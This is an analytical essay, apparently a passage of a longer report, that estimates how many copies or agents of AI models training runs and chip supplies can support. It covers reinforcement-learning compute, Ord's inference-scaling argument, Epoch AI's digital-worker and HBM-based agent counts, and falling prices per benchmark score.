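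GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, seems to support this. According to Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026), it trained for 90 to 120 days on 100,000 chips at a data centre in Abilene, Texas, at an estimated cost of $500 million to $1 billion. If each chip performed 10^15 useful FLOP per second, about 40% of the 16-bit peak of Nvidia's GB200, the run took 0.8 to 1.0 × 10^27 FLOP. GPT-5 would have needed about that much to continue the old trend, according to Transformer. If the chips were H100s, the total would be a third as large, which is within the range for GPT-4.5. Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang expects OpenAI's next training run to use 400,000 chips.

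OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model's abilities to both pretraining and reinforcement learning, but little is known about the model's size. In *OpenAI曝光GPT-6！传10万亿参数，8月强行发布*, the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 repeats an unconfirmed leak that GPT-6 has 10 trillion parameters, compared with an estimated 1.8 trillion for GPT-4. Even if the leak is right, the number of copies depends on how many of those parameters are active for each token.

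*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) found that models of known size have shrunk by about 42% a year relative to the Chinchilla study's recommended size for their training compute, counting only active parameters. Ruiloba Portilla did this work as a fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

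### Reinforcement learning in the count

The 3D identity measures a training budget in tokens of text, which works only if nearly all the compute goes into learning from text. In reinforcement learning, the model also writes its own attempts, at 2N FLOP per token, and then learns from them at 6N. If the model trains on D tokens of text, writes G tokens in its attempts and learns from L of them, the total is

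6ND + 2NG + 6NL

Dividing by 2N, the cost of one token in use, gives the number of tokens that the same compute could produce afterwards:

3D + G + 3L

When the developer uses every attempt once, L equals G, and each generated token adds four tokens to the total. Developers may discard some attempts, which makes L smaller than G.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens of text, then uses as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, as xAI reportedly did with Grok 4. The table shows two ways to use the reinforcement learning compute.

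| Training | Tokens generated | Generated tokens learned from | Share of all training compute spent on generation | Tokens in use for the same compute | Copies for a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0 | 0 | 0% | 60 trillion | 190,000 |
| Text, then learning from every attempt | 15 trillion | 15 trillion | 12.5% | 120 trillion | 380,000 |
| Text, then learning from a third of the attempts | 30 trillion | 10 trillion | 25% | 120 trillion | 380,000 |

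In the last two rows, the model trained on the same amount of text as in the first, but the budget supports twice as many copies. An estimate based only on the amount of text would therefore be half the correct number. The split of compute between generating and learning doesn't affect the number of copies, which depends only on total compute and compute per token.

The error would be smaller for earlier reasoning models. Epoch AI assumed, when estimating the cost of OpenAI's o-series (which includes o1 and o3), that the additional training took 1% to 30% as much compute as training the base model. Under that assumption, the 3D identity undercounts copies by at most about a quarter.

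Comparing chip time instead of FLOP gives lower token counts. Suppose again that chips reach 40% of their peak speed in learning and 10% in generation, whether during training or in use. In the last row of the table, generation then takes 25% of the FLOP but 57% of the chip time. If the chips ran for as many hours after training as during it, they would produce 52.5 trillion tokens instead of 120 trillion. Without reinforcement learning, the figure would fall from 60 trillion to 15 trillion. The drop is proportionally smaller with reinforcement learning because the chips already spent much of the training run generating tokens at the slower speed.

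### Ord's argument about deployment

Reinforcement learning also leads a reasoning model to write out a long chain of steps before it answers, and the user pays for those steps on every task. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a 2025 technical report for the research organisation GovAI, Toby Ord argues that this could greatly reduce a new model's effect on the day it is ready.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic has estimated that the chips used to train a frontier model can run "millions" of copies of it. When developers improve a model through more pretraining, they use the extra compute only once. If they instead get the same improvement by using 100 times as much inference compute on each task, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks at once.

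Ord notes that one can also think of there being as many copies as before, each running 100 times slower. Amodei estimates that AI systems work at 10 to 100 times human speed, so systems that reason this much might be slower than people. Either way, the copies together finish the same amount of work per day.

The 1% figure assumes that the two models need the same compute per token, but a model that gains its ability from pretraining will often be larger. Ord cites Villalobos and Atkinson's estimate that using 10 times the inference compute can improve performance as much as using 3 to 10 times the pretraining compute. By that estimate, 100 times the inference compute is equivalent to roughly 10 to 100 times the pretraining compute. A compute-optimal model with that much more pretraining compute would have 3 to 10 times as many parameters.

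Suppose some chips can finish 100 tasks an hour when a model gives short answers. The same chips would finish one task an hour if the model did 100 times as much reasoning, and 10 to 32 if they ran the larger model with short answers. The reasoning model therefore finishes about 3% to 10% as many tasks as the larger model on the same chips, not 1%. But the difference per training run is larger than Ord's figure. The larger model's training run used 10 to 100 times as much compute, enough to finish 320 to 1,000 tasks in the time that the compute from the reasoning model's run would finish one.

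Users can also decide how much reasoning each task gets. Ord's example is using 1,000 times as much on a hard mathematics problem as on a simple question. This is impossible with a larger model, which uses more compute on every task. The loss applies only to tasks that need long reasoning, and it is limited because current methods stop improving beyond a certain amount of inference.

### Using long reasoning to train a cheaper model

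Ord distinguishes inference during deployment from inference during training. A developer can run a model at great length to produce good answers, then train a model on them. In mathematics or programming, where programs can check the results, the developer keeps the best proofs and code and adds them to the data for the next pretraining run. Users then benefit from that reasoning without the new model having to repeat it on every task.

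A more ambitious version repeats the process. The developer improves a model's answers by giving it much more inference, then trains a new model to give the improved answers without the long reasoning. The new model then gets extra inference, and its answers train the next one. Ord calls this "iterated distillation and amplification".

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go in this way. The model suggested moves and estimated who was winning, while a search program called it thousands of times to look ahead. After every 25,000 games, DeepMind trained the model to predict the moves the search had chosen. In 36 hours the system surpassed AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and after 40 days it reached a rating of 5,185, compared with 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee. The final model still played at a professional level without any search, with a rating of 3,055,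 so training had moved much of the search's skill into the model. Running the model without search used less computation but lowered its rating by more than 2,000 points.

A rough calculation shows why a developer might try this with a language model. Suppose the model answers 100 million questions with 10,000 tokens of reasoning each, then trains on answers shortened to 1,000 tokens. By the formula above, this takes as much compute as 1.3 trillion tokens of ordinary use. If the trained model can answer equally well in 1,000 tokens, it saves 9,000 tokens per question, which makes up for the compute used after 144 million questions. At 10 tokens a second each, 100,000 copies would answer that many questions in 40 hours.

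The calculation assumes that the shorter answers are just as good. Ord warns that the gains from repeating the process may soon level off, that each step may need a larger model, and that the process may work only in subjects like mathematics and programming. As of October 2025, he had seen no developer use it successfully on language models. The LMSYS experiment with Qwen3.5 achieved the more modest result of training a student model to learn its teacher's shorter reasoning without losing performance.

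### Epoch AI's reply: the cost of a given ability falls

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees with much of Ord's analysis, including that reinforcement learning makes new tasks possible largely by letting models use longer outputs, which users pay for every time. But it expects the cost of any given ability to fall quickly, because smaller models come to match earlier large ones, models learn to reason more concisely, and chips and software improve.

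Its main example is FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of them at its high reasoning setting. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million tokens at its low setting. The number of tokens fell almost ninefold in eight months, but the cost fell only about threefold because each GPT-5.2 token was more expensive. If prices reflect the compute needed, the same chips could run only about a third as many copies of GPT-5.2, but together those copies would solve about three times as many problems in the same time.

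A threefold fall in eight months is equivalent to about a fivefold fall in a year, which is at the lower end of Epoch AI's very rough general estimate of 5 to 10 times. Epoch AI warns that the fall may slow, since very small models may never have strong general abilities. Distilled models also tend to do better on benchmarks than in other uses, which would exaggerate the trend. Ruiloba Portilla found that the median cost of running a collection of tests fell much faster, by 73 times a year. Other ways of averaging the same data gave falls of between 27 and 32,000 times.

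Epoch AI also questions Ord's claim that reinforcement learning is extremely inefficient. Ord based this claim on slopes he read from OpenAI's charts for o1. On a mathematics competition, using 100 times the inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times the reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The second slope is about half the first, so matching the gain from 100 times the inference compute would take 10,000 times the reinforcement learning compute. Epoch AI objects that the charts have few points and no numbers on the compute axis. In another study, a newer training method had more than twice the slope of a standard one, though at a much smaller scale. Doubling the reinforcement learning slope would reduce Ord's factor from 10,000 to 100, so the figure is too uncertain to support strong conclusions.

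Costs have fallen for what models can already do, but new records often still take long reasoning. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) find in *The Price of Progress* that the price of a given score falls very fast, but that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks was possible only with more costly models. Ruiloba Portilla found that the number of tokens used to reach the highest score generally grew from one half-year to the next, with a test of long documents as the main exception. Astra is a partial counterexample. OpenAI reports that in simulations of OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. But we can't tell from these times how much compute each minute took.

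Some of the growth in tokens also comes from larger tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates larger tasks from using more compute on the same task. If a model uses 40 times as many tokens for a week's work as for an hour's, its copies finish fewer tasks but still do the same number of hours of human work. In a related post, Redwood Research estimates that frontier models complete tasks for roughly 3% of what a person would cost, at the task length where they succeed half the time, and that this share has not risen as tasks have grown. Ord's reduction to 1% would therefore apply to a model that needs 100 times the compute for the same work, but not to one that uses that compute to do 100 times as much work.

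### Copies that write tokens and copies that finish tasks

Ruiloba Portilla's measurements let us compare the two ways of counting. He combined published test results with estimates of training compute and looked at the best models for each number of tokens. On the science test GPQA-Diamond, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to reach 70%, while models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300. That is 14 times fewer, or 1.2 orders of magnitude, though he reports 1.4.

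If both models have compute-optimal proportions, the one with ten times the training compute has 3.2 times as many parameters. The table sets the smaller model's results to 1.

| | 10^24 FLOP model | 10^25 FLOP model |
|---|---|---|
| Copies per unit of compute | 1 | 0.32 |
| Tests finished at 70%, per unit of compute | 1 | 4.5 |
| Copies for a year per training run | 1 | 3.2 |
| Tests finished at 70%, per training run | 1 | 45 |

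The smaller model generates more tokens on the same chips, but the larger one finishes more tests because it needs much less reasoning for each. The factor of 4.5 is only a rough guide, because real models with these budgets will not have exactly these proportions and the training compute of most closed models is itself an estimate.

The balance also varies with the task. Ruiloba Portilla compared gpt-oss-120b with the smaller gpt-oss-20b, which took a ninth of the training compute and uses 3.6 billion active parameters instead of 5.1 billion. The same chips have enough arithmetic speed to run 1.4 times as many copies of the smaller model. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model's score rose about five times as fast as the smaller model's when both used more tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests agents that use tools, the smaller model gained more from the extra tokens.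 The additional copies are therefore more useful on some tasks than on others, as with the small models that make repeated attempts.

How many tasks GPT-5 can finish on the same chips as GPT-4.5 depends on the ratio of their active parameters and the ratio of the tokens they generate per task. OpenAI has published neither ratio. If GPT-5 has a third of GPT-4.5's active parameters, the same chips can run three times as many copies of it. Those copies would finish more tasks in total only if GPT-5 generates less than three times as many tokens per task. If it generates ten times as many, they would finish only 30% as many tasks as the GPT-4.5 copies. But even a slow copy of GPT-5 gets more done on problems that GPT-4.5 can't solve however long it runs.

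## Epoch AI's estimates of how many agents the chips can run

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated how much human work OpenAI's models could do, based on the chips the company has for running them. The estimate doesn't use the size of any training run, so it is a version of the copies-per-unit-of-compute measure, applied to one company.

The result was 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. A digital worker is enough AI output to match one person's working day on tasks that AI can already do. Epoch AI stresses that OpenAI could not replace 7 million employees, because its models can't do everything a person does in a job.

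### From chips to tokens

Relying on reports by the news site The Information, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips and used about 44% of them, or about 480,000, to run models. Epoch AI assumed that the chips ran at 5% to 30% of peak speed, using four-bit arithmetic on chips that support it and 8-bit arithmetic on the rest. At 12% of peak speed, 480,000 H100s would do about 10^25 FLOP a day.

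Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 has 50 to 300 billion active parameters, so each token takes 100 to 600 billion FLOP. The chips could then process 17 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

Epoch AI also estimated the number of tokens from usage. ChatGPT sent roughly 4 billion messages a day, and Epoch AI assumed they averaged 4,000 tokens each. Adding a quarter for developers who call the models from their own software gives 20 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI combined the two approaches and got a median of 19 trillion. For comparison, Google reported processing 980 trillion tokens in July 2025, or about 32 trillion a day.

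The first approach measures what the chips could produce, and the second measures what users received. If generating 19 trillion tokens took 10^25 FLOP, each token took about 530 billion FLOP, which implies a model with about 260 billion active parameters. But the chips also process the tokens users send. If they process one input token for every output token, the implied size falls to about 130 billion.

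If each copy writes 10 tokens a second, 19 trillion tokens a day is the output of 22 million copies. Epoch AI's figure is lower, at 7 million workers, because each worker accounts for about 2.7 million tokens a day, three times what a copy writes at that speed.

### From tokens to working days

Epoch AI converted tokens to human work in two ways. In the first, it assumed that people think at about 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. If a GPT-5 token is worth as much as a token of human thought, 19 trillion tokens equal the work of about 80 million people.

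The second estimate uses software tasks from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. GPT-5 typically uses 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. An eight-hour working day therefore takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, and the same token output equals the work of 2.4 to 24 million people.

The next table shows how much each input contributes to the uncertainty in the estimate that starts from the chips. It treats the ranges as independent and compares the squares of their logarithms, because independent uncertainties combine this way when the inputs are multiplied.

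| Input | Range | Factor between the ends | Share of the spread (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per working day | 240,000 to 8 million | 33 | 65% |
| Active parameters | 50 to 300 billion | 6 | 17% |
| Utilization | 5% to 30% | 6 | 17% |
| OpenAI's total chips | 0.8 to 1.4 million H100 equivalents | 1.75 | 2% |

The unknown size of GPT-5 therefore matters much less than the unknown number of tokens in a day's work. It matters less still in the blended estimate, because the number of messages doesn't depend on the model's size. Together, these ranges would produce an interval whose upper end is about 80 times its lower end. In the published interval the ratio is 750, so Epoch AI probably included more uncertainty in its calculation than the ranges in its post show.

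The published median of 7 million is close to the estimate from the METR tasks alone, which is about 7.5 million at the middle of its range. The median therefore reflects programming more than other work. Epoch AI points out that GPT-5 translates text with far fewer tokens than a person's thinking time would suggest, so 7 million may be far too low for translation.

### The comparison with the brain

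Some earlier estimates divided a stock of compute by the computing power of a human brain, much as Karnofsky did with his training run. Epoch AI applies this method to OpenAI's 10^25 FLOP a day, using 10^15 FLOP per second for the brain. It gets about 100,000 workers, which it says is roughly 500 times smaller than its own estimate.

The ratio of 500 is wrong by Epoch AI's own numbers. A brain uses 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP per day, so the compute would run 116,000 brains. Seven million digital workers is 60 times that number, or 70 times the rounded figure of 100,000. That ratio of 500 would require about 50 million digital workers.

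Even the ratio of 60 overstates the difference, because Epoch AI's workers do eight hours a day and the simulated brains run for 24. If the brains are also counted in eight-hour days, the same compute gives 347,000 brain-equivalents, and the ratio falls to 20. It would fall to 2 if the brain were assumed to use 10^14 FLOP per second, as in Karnofsky's calculation.

### Starting from memory

Epoch AI acknowledged in a footnote to the 2025 estimate that memory bandwidth usually limits how fast models can write long texts, and suggested that a more detailed calculation could add up the companies' memory bandwidth. Its next estimate starts from the supply of memory, not its bandwidth.

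Jason Li's October 2026 report *How many AI agents could run on the AI chips shipped through 2027?* combines memory supply with serving benchmarks and the hourly cost of agent work. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page gives the report's result as 33 to 171 million agents running at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open models.

AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted next to the processor. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) explains that HBM supply limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. It therefore estimates the total number of agents by converting projected HBM shipments from 2025 to 2027 into the number of GB300 chips they could equip, then multiplying by the number of agents that can share one chip. An agent is one continuously running session of a model like those behind Claude Code or OpenAI's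 Codex.

Memory makers can't easily raise this supply before the end of 2027. The Standard's *Micron's AI-fueled revenue forecast blows past estimates, backlog swells* quotes Manish Bhatia, president of the memory maker Micron, calling memory "the chief constraint in AI". Micron already has agreements for most of its 2027 HBM output. It expects the first wafers from its expansion in mid-2027, and its factories then take several quarters to reach meaningful volume.

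The bandwidth of this memory also limits the number of agents. Epoch AI estimates that the AI chips shipped so far can read 68 to 75 million terabytes a second from HBM, and that this total grows by a factor of 4.0 to 4.5 a year. A copy of DeepSeek-V3 with a text of 128,000 tokens reads about 9 gigabytes of working memory for each token it writes. A bandwidth of 70 million terabytes a second would therefore be enough for 780 million such copies if each wrote 10 tokens a second, or 156 million if each wrote 50. Both figures are upper limits, since the chips also have to read the model's parameters.

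However, not all shipped chips can run agents. Some are waiting for a data centre, others wear out, and developers need many for training. When Li and Bye calculate revenue, they assume that a fifth of the hardware runs agents for customers. At that share, the range falls to 7–34 million frontier agents, spread over the whole industry. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's list.

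### Agents per chip

Li and Bye use serving benchmarks for DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open mixture-of-experts model, to estimate that the same supply of hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents. That is 11 to 58 times as many as it could run using frontier models.

The AA-AgentPerf benchmark measures how many agents a chip can serve at once. Nvidia says it replays recorded programming sessions in which a model alternates between reasoning and using tools. Each agent must get its first token within a set time and the rest at a minimum speed. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports Nvidia's own results for DeepSeek V4 Pro: 57.5 agents per GB300 and 1.4 per H200, an older chip.

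Dividing 1.9 billion by 57.5 gives 33 million chips. If Li and Bye used this benchmark, their lowest frontier estimate corresponds to one agent per chip and the highest to about five. The exact match at the lower end suggests that they did, though it could be a coincidence.

Several differences between the models could produce the gap. DeepSeek stores V4's experts in about four bits and compresses the working memory of each copy. A GB300 has 288 gigabytes of memory, so 57.5 agents sharing one chip can have at most about 5 gigabytes each. Frontier models may use more active parameters per token and may need more working memory, but their developers publish neither figure.

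Part of the gap may come from the counting method. Outsiders can't run closed models on their own chips to measure agents per chip, so they probably have to estimate the number from the price of an hour of agent work, which includes the developer's profit. If a developer charges three times what the computing costs, and outsiders treat the whole price as chip time, the true number of agents is three times their estimate.

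Li and Bye's revenue estimate gives a rough idea of these prices. They expect revenue of $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year if a fifth of the compute serves customers at current prices. That is $45 to $92 per agent-hour if the chips can run 33 million agents, and $9 to $18 if they can run 171 million. For comparison, a software engineer's time costs $50 to $100 an hour, according to the 2025 post.

The gap of 11 to 58 is an upper estimate of how many more copies a compact design allows at equal capability, because DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier models are not equally capable. If an agent on the cheaper model needs several attempts at a task or fails it, part of the extra capacity is wasted.

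### How much the workload matters

Another measurement of the same DeepSeek model seems to allow far more agents, but it probably counts input tokens, most of them loaded from working memory, as well as the tokens agents write. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek V4 Pro on B300* reports 71,955 tokens a second per chip on an agentic programming workload, with each user getting 50 tokens a second. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 1,439 agents per chip, 25 times Nvidia's result on similar hardware. An agent sends its whole record back to the model at every step, so the number of tokens processed is a poor measure of how many agents are writing.

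Epoch AI has since developed a measure for this kind of work, the Inference Performance Index, which estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when each has 262,000 tokens already in working memory and about 1,000 new ones to process. According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the world's capacity for such work grew 4.6-fold from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026. The Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) adds that peak 8-bit arithmetic speed grew only 2.6-fold. A count based on arithmetic speed alone would have missed more than half of the growth in capacity.

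By this index, a GB300 has 8 times the capacity of an H200. In Nvidia's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, the ratio is 41. The model's size probably widens the gap. At about four bits each, its 1.6 trillion parameters fill roughly three-quarters of the memory in a machine with eight H200s, while the GB300 system spreads them over 72 connected chips.

The index also needs correcting because real software doesn't reach the calculated throughput. When Epoch AI tested the index on the open model Kimi K3, a GB300 reached only about half that throughput.

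### An agent's hours

Li and Bye convert agents to employees by hours worked alone. An agent can run 168 hours a week and a full-time employee works 40, so each agent counts as 4.2 employees. The frontier range becomes 140 to 700 million employees, compared with about 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. The 1.9 billion DeepSeek agents become 8 billion employees.

The conversions from 2025 would give different results. An agent that writes 50 tokens a second continuously produces 30 million tokens a week. That equals 2.4 employees using the middle of the METR range, or 25 using the speed of human thought. Real agents also wait for programs to run and web pages to load, which lowers their output but not the hours they are counted as working.

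None of these conversions measures whether the agents' work is good enough to use. In November 2026 Epoch AI published a test of six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on its own staff's tasks. According to Epoch AI's *Publications*, none met the standard it sets for employees. The work of many agents may also be hard to combine. In another Epoch AI report, Phil Trammell argues that even millions of virtual researchers could make only limited progress if nobody can divide up their work and combine the results.

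### Other counts

*Counting AGIs*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, estimates how many systems with human-level general ability could run when the first one arrives. It bases its count on the compute of one training run, on the grounds that competition between companies or national security restrictions would keep a developer from getting much more. But a company whose systems could do any remote job would earn enough to rent more chips, and might keep renting until it had all it could get.

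The post also quotes earlier estimates, including Amodei's "millions of instances", which came up in Ord's argument about deployment, and one by Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Davidson estimated that OpenAI could run 300,000 copies of GPT-4 at 10 words a second. He expected the number to grow tenfold with each generation, to 3 million for GPT-5 and 30 million for GPT-6.

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress, includes a similar estimate for one leading company. Its *Compute Forecast* estimates that 6% of the company's compute runs about a million copies at 50 times human speed. The calculation uses memory bandwidth and assumes chips specialized for inference. The forecast projects that the world's stock of AI chips will reach the equivalent of 100 million H100s by the end of 2027.

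| Estimate | Count | Compute counted | Speed | Unit of work | Model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | 7 million | OpenAI's chips for running models | about 31 tokens a second, averaged over the day | an eight-hour working day | 50–300 billion active parameters |
| Brain-based, same chips | 116,000 | OpenAI's chips for running models | one brain | a brain running all day | 10^15 FLOP per second |
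| Li and Bye, frontier models | 33–171 million | chips built with the HBM shipped in 2025–2027 | not counted | a session running all week | unpublished |
| Li and Bye, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.9 billion | chips built with the HBM shipped in 2025–2027 | not counted | a session running all week | 1.6 trillion parameters in total |
| AI 2027 | 1 million | 6% of one company's compute | 500 words a second | a copy at 50 times human speed | a projected future model |
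| Amodei | "millions" | the resources that trained the model | 10–100 times human speed | one instance | a hypothetical future model |
| Davidson | 300,000 | the chips that trained GPT-4 | 10 words a second | one copy | GPT-4, unpublished |

Adjusting for speed changes the ranking a great deal. The million copies in *AI 2027*, at 500 words a second, produce as many tokens as 67 million copies at 10 tokens a second, so their output is three times that of Epoch AI's 7 million workers. Davidson's 300,000 copies are equivalent to only 400,000 copies at 10 tokens a second.

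The 3D identity can be used to check the counts that start from training. Over 100 days, Davidson's copies of GPT-4 would write about 35 trillion tokens. If the training also took 100 days, it used as much compute as training on 12 trillion tokens of text, which is plausible for a model of that time. The tenfold growth per generation in his counts also follows from the 20-token rule, if training compute keeps growing as it did before GPT-5.

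Amodei's estimate requires much more training compute. Epoch AI's figure for the speed of human thought puts ten times human speed at about 84 tokens a second. A million instances at that speed would write about 660 trillion tokens in three months, so three months of training would have to use as much compute as training on 220 trillion tokens. This is 15 times what DeepSeek used for V3, and at 100 times human speed it would be 150 times. Reinforcement learning could account for part of that compute.

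### What fewer active parameters would change

Epoch AI's range for GPT-5 spans a factor of six in active parameters. The next table shows how each estimate changes if active parameters fall sixfold, with the chips, speed and unit of work held fixed. The third column assumes that the chip capacity each copy needs falls in proportion to its active parameters. The last column assumes that half of that capacity initially goes to working memory that doesn't shrink, so the number of copies rises only by a factor of 1.7.

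| Estimate | As published | Cost falls with parameters | Half the cost is working memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | 7 million | 42 million | 12 million |
| Brain-based, same chips | 116,000 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| Li and Bye, frontier models | 33–171 million | 200 million–1 billion | 57–290 million |
| Li and Bye, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.9 billion | 11 billion | 3.3 billion |
| AI 2027 | 1 million | 6 million | 1.7 million |
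| Amodei | "millions" | 6 times as many | 1.7 times as many |
| Davidson | 300,000 | 1.8 million | 510,000 |

Epoch AI's 2025 estimate assumes that chips, not users' demand, determine the number of tokens. Overtraining, distillation, quantization and mixture-of-experts don't change the brain-based count because it includes no AI model.

Amodei's and Davidson's counts rise only if the developer trains the smaller model with as much compute as before, either by using six times as much text or by adding reinforcement learning. If the amount of text stays the same, the 3D identity gives the same number of copies.

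## How the savings combine, and what falling prices show

Overtraining, distillation, sparsity and quantization each let the same chips run more copies at equal ability. Multiplying the four gains together would give a very large total even if each were modest. Villalobos and Atkinson expect the combined gain to be smaller than that product, because two techniques interfere when they save compute by the same mechanism.

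Their example is overtraining combined with pruning. Pruning removes a finished model's smallest weights, retrains what is left, and repeats this several times. Shrinking a model to a tenth of its size by removing 20% of the remaining weights each round takes about 4.5 times the original training compute. Overtraining and pruning both work by making the model smaller, so an overtrained model, which is already small for its ability, has less left to prune.

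Techniques should combine better when they work by different mechanisms. Villalobos and Atkinson tested one such pair on the board game Hex, varying both the size of a model and how much it searched before each move. The savings very nearly multiplied. For most tasks, they expect combined savings of at most a hundredfold or a thousandfold, because a third technique usually shares a mechanism with one of the first two. That range is their judgment, supported by a single experiment.

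### Four savings on one baseline

By this rule, distillation and overtraining should overlap most, because both reduce the number of parameters, and quantization should overlap least, because it reduces the bits per parameter. The factors from earlier sections allow only a rough, illustrative calculation, because they come from different models, tests and companies.

The baseline is a dense, compute-optimal model that runs at 16 bits. Measured separately, the savings are a factor of about 4 from overtraining (Llama 3 8B, by the replicated loss formula), 7 from sparsity (Ant Group's Ling-mini-beta), 2 from distillation (Qwen3-4B against an 8B model trained by reinforcement learning) and 4 from four-bit arithmetic. Multiplying these factors as if they were independent gives about 224.

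The first correction is that overtraining and sparsity reduce model size less together than their separate factors imply. Ant Group's dense model has 6.1 billion parameters and was already overtrained, on 1 trillion tokens, or 164 per parameter. By the replicated formula, it performs like a compute-optimal model with about 14 billion parameters, so it needs 2.4 times fewer. Ling-mini-beta matches it with 0.85 billion active parameters. Together the two steps reduce active parameters by a factor of 17, compared with 28 for the separate factors. More training text would recover part of the difference, but sparse models already need more text per active parameter.

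The savings from distillation and overtraining overlap less than one might expect. Distillation saved a further factor of 2 on Alibaba's models, which had already trained on thousands of tokens per parameter. That factor holds only for mathematics and programming, and the saving on science questions is smaller.

For quantization, the earlier estimate for Llama 3 8B was 2.3 at equal quality, provided the developer simulates the rounding during training.

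| Technique | Saving measured separately | Saving in combination |
|---|---|---|
| Overtraining | 4 | 2.4 |
| Sparsity | 7 | 2.5–7 |
| Distillation | 2 | 1–2 |
| Quantization | 4 | 2.3 |
| Product | 224 | 14–77 |

Sparsity has the widest range, and much of it comes from differences in the share of parameters each model uses per token. DeepSeekMoE, which gives the low value, uses 18%, while Ling-mini-beta uses 5%. Distillation is the least certain factor because it rests on one company's comparison, which doesn't show how large a model the 4B student would match across all subjects.

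The combined saving also applies only to arithmetic. If half of the chip capacity a copy needs goes to working memory that doesn't shrink, even a 77-fold saving on the other half only about doubles the number of copies.

The number of copies per training run changes much less than the number per unit of compute. The compute-optimal 14-billion-parameter model would train on about 290 billion tokens, while Ling-mini-beta trained on 1 trillion. By the 3D identity, Ling-mini-beta's run therefore supports 3.5 times as many copies, with about a fifth of the training compute. Training at 16 bits and running at 4 bits could raise that ratio to as much as 14.

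### Falling prices for the same score

The prices customers pay reflect the combined effect of these savings, so they offer an outside check. In *The plunging price of thought* (2026), Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI estimate that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. For each score on five tests of mathematics, science and games, they find the cheapest model that reaches it at each date, counting both the number of tokens it uses and the price per token (Pplware, *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*).

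OpenAI's o3 answered 81% of the GPQA-Diamond science questions correctly at an average cost of $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for $0.0004, a fall of about 725 times. Some of that fall had nothing to do with the model's design. Willison (2026), in *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6*, reports that OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% in July 2026 and credited better load balancing and faster inference software. If Epoch AI used the new price, that cut accounts for a factor of five in the total fall.

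Costs fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score, by an average of 66% a quarter across the five tests. Two years later, they fall by 32% a quarter. Over a year, the first rate would cut costs about 75-fold and the second less than fivefold. This may be because the first developer to reach a new level can charge extra until competitors catch up, though the study doesn't test that explanation. Developers may also train their models for familiar tests. According to Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing*, costs fell more slowly on tests with randomized elements, which are harder to prepare for.

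Gundlach and colleagues find a slower decline, of 5- to 10-fold a year. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a test by archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They then dropped every model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price, and fitted

log(price) = constant + b × log(Y / (1 − Y)) + r × time

Y is the share of questions a model answers correctly, and r is the change in price over time at a fixed score. The next table shows the factors by which prices fell per year, with 90% confidence intervals.

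| Models | Science (GPQA-Diamond) | Competition mathematics (mock AIME) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5.3 (2.4–11.5) | 11.7 (5.3–25.9) |
| Open models only | 4.6 (2.2–9.6) | 4.7 (1.9–11.3) |
| Open models, after hardware gains | 3.2 (1.5–6.8) | 3.3 (1.4–7.9) |

Anyone can offer an open model as a service, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it. Gundlach and colleagues therefore attribute part of the difference between the first two rows to competition, which reduces the profits on closed models. They then divide by the yearly improvement in chips, which leaves about threefold a year, and call this algorithmic progress.

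The two studies' results are closer than their headline figures suggest. Epoch AI's estimate of a 13-fold decline is well inside the other study's interval for mathematics. Epoch AI's data also run into 2026, and Tom's Hardware describes a sharp fall in the cost of FrontierMath scores in the middle of that year, after the other study's data end. Both results differ more from those of an older Epoch AI study, which found that prices per token fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year. Newer models often write far more tokens per answer, so the price per token falls faster than the cost of an answer.

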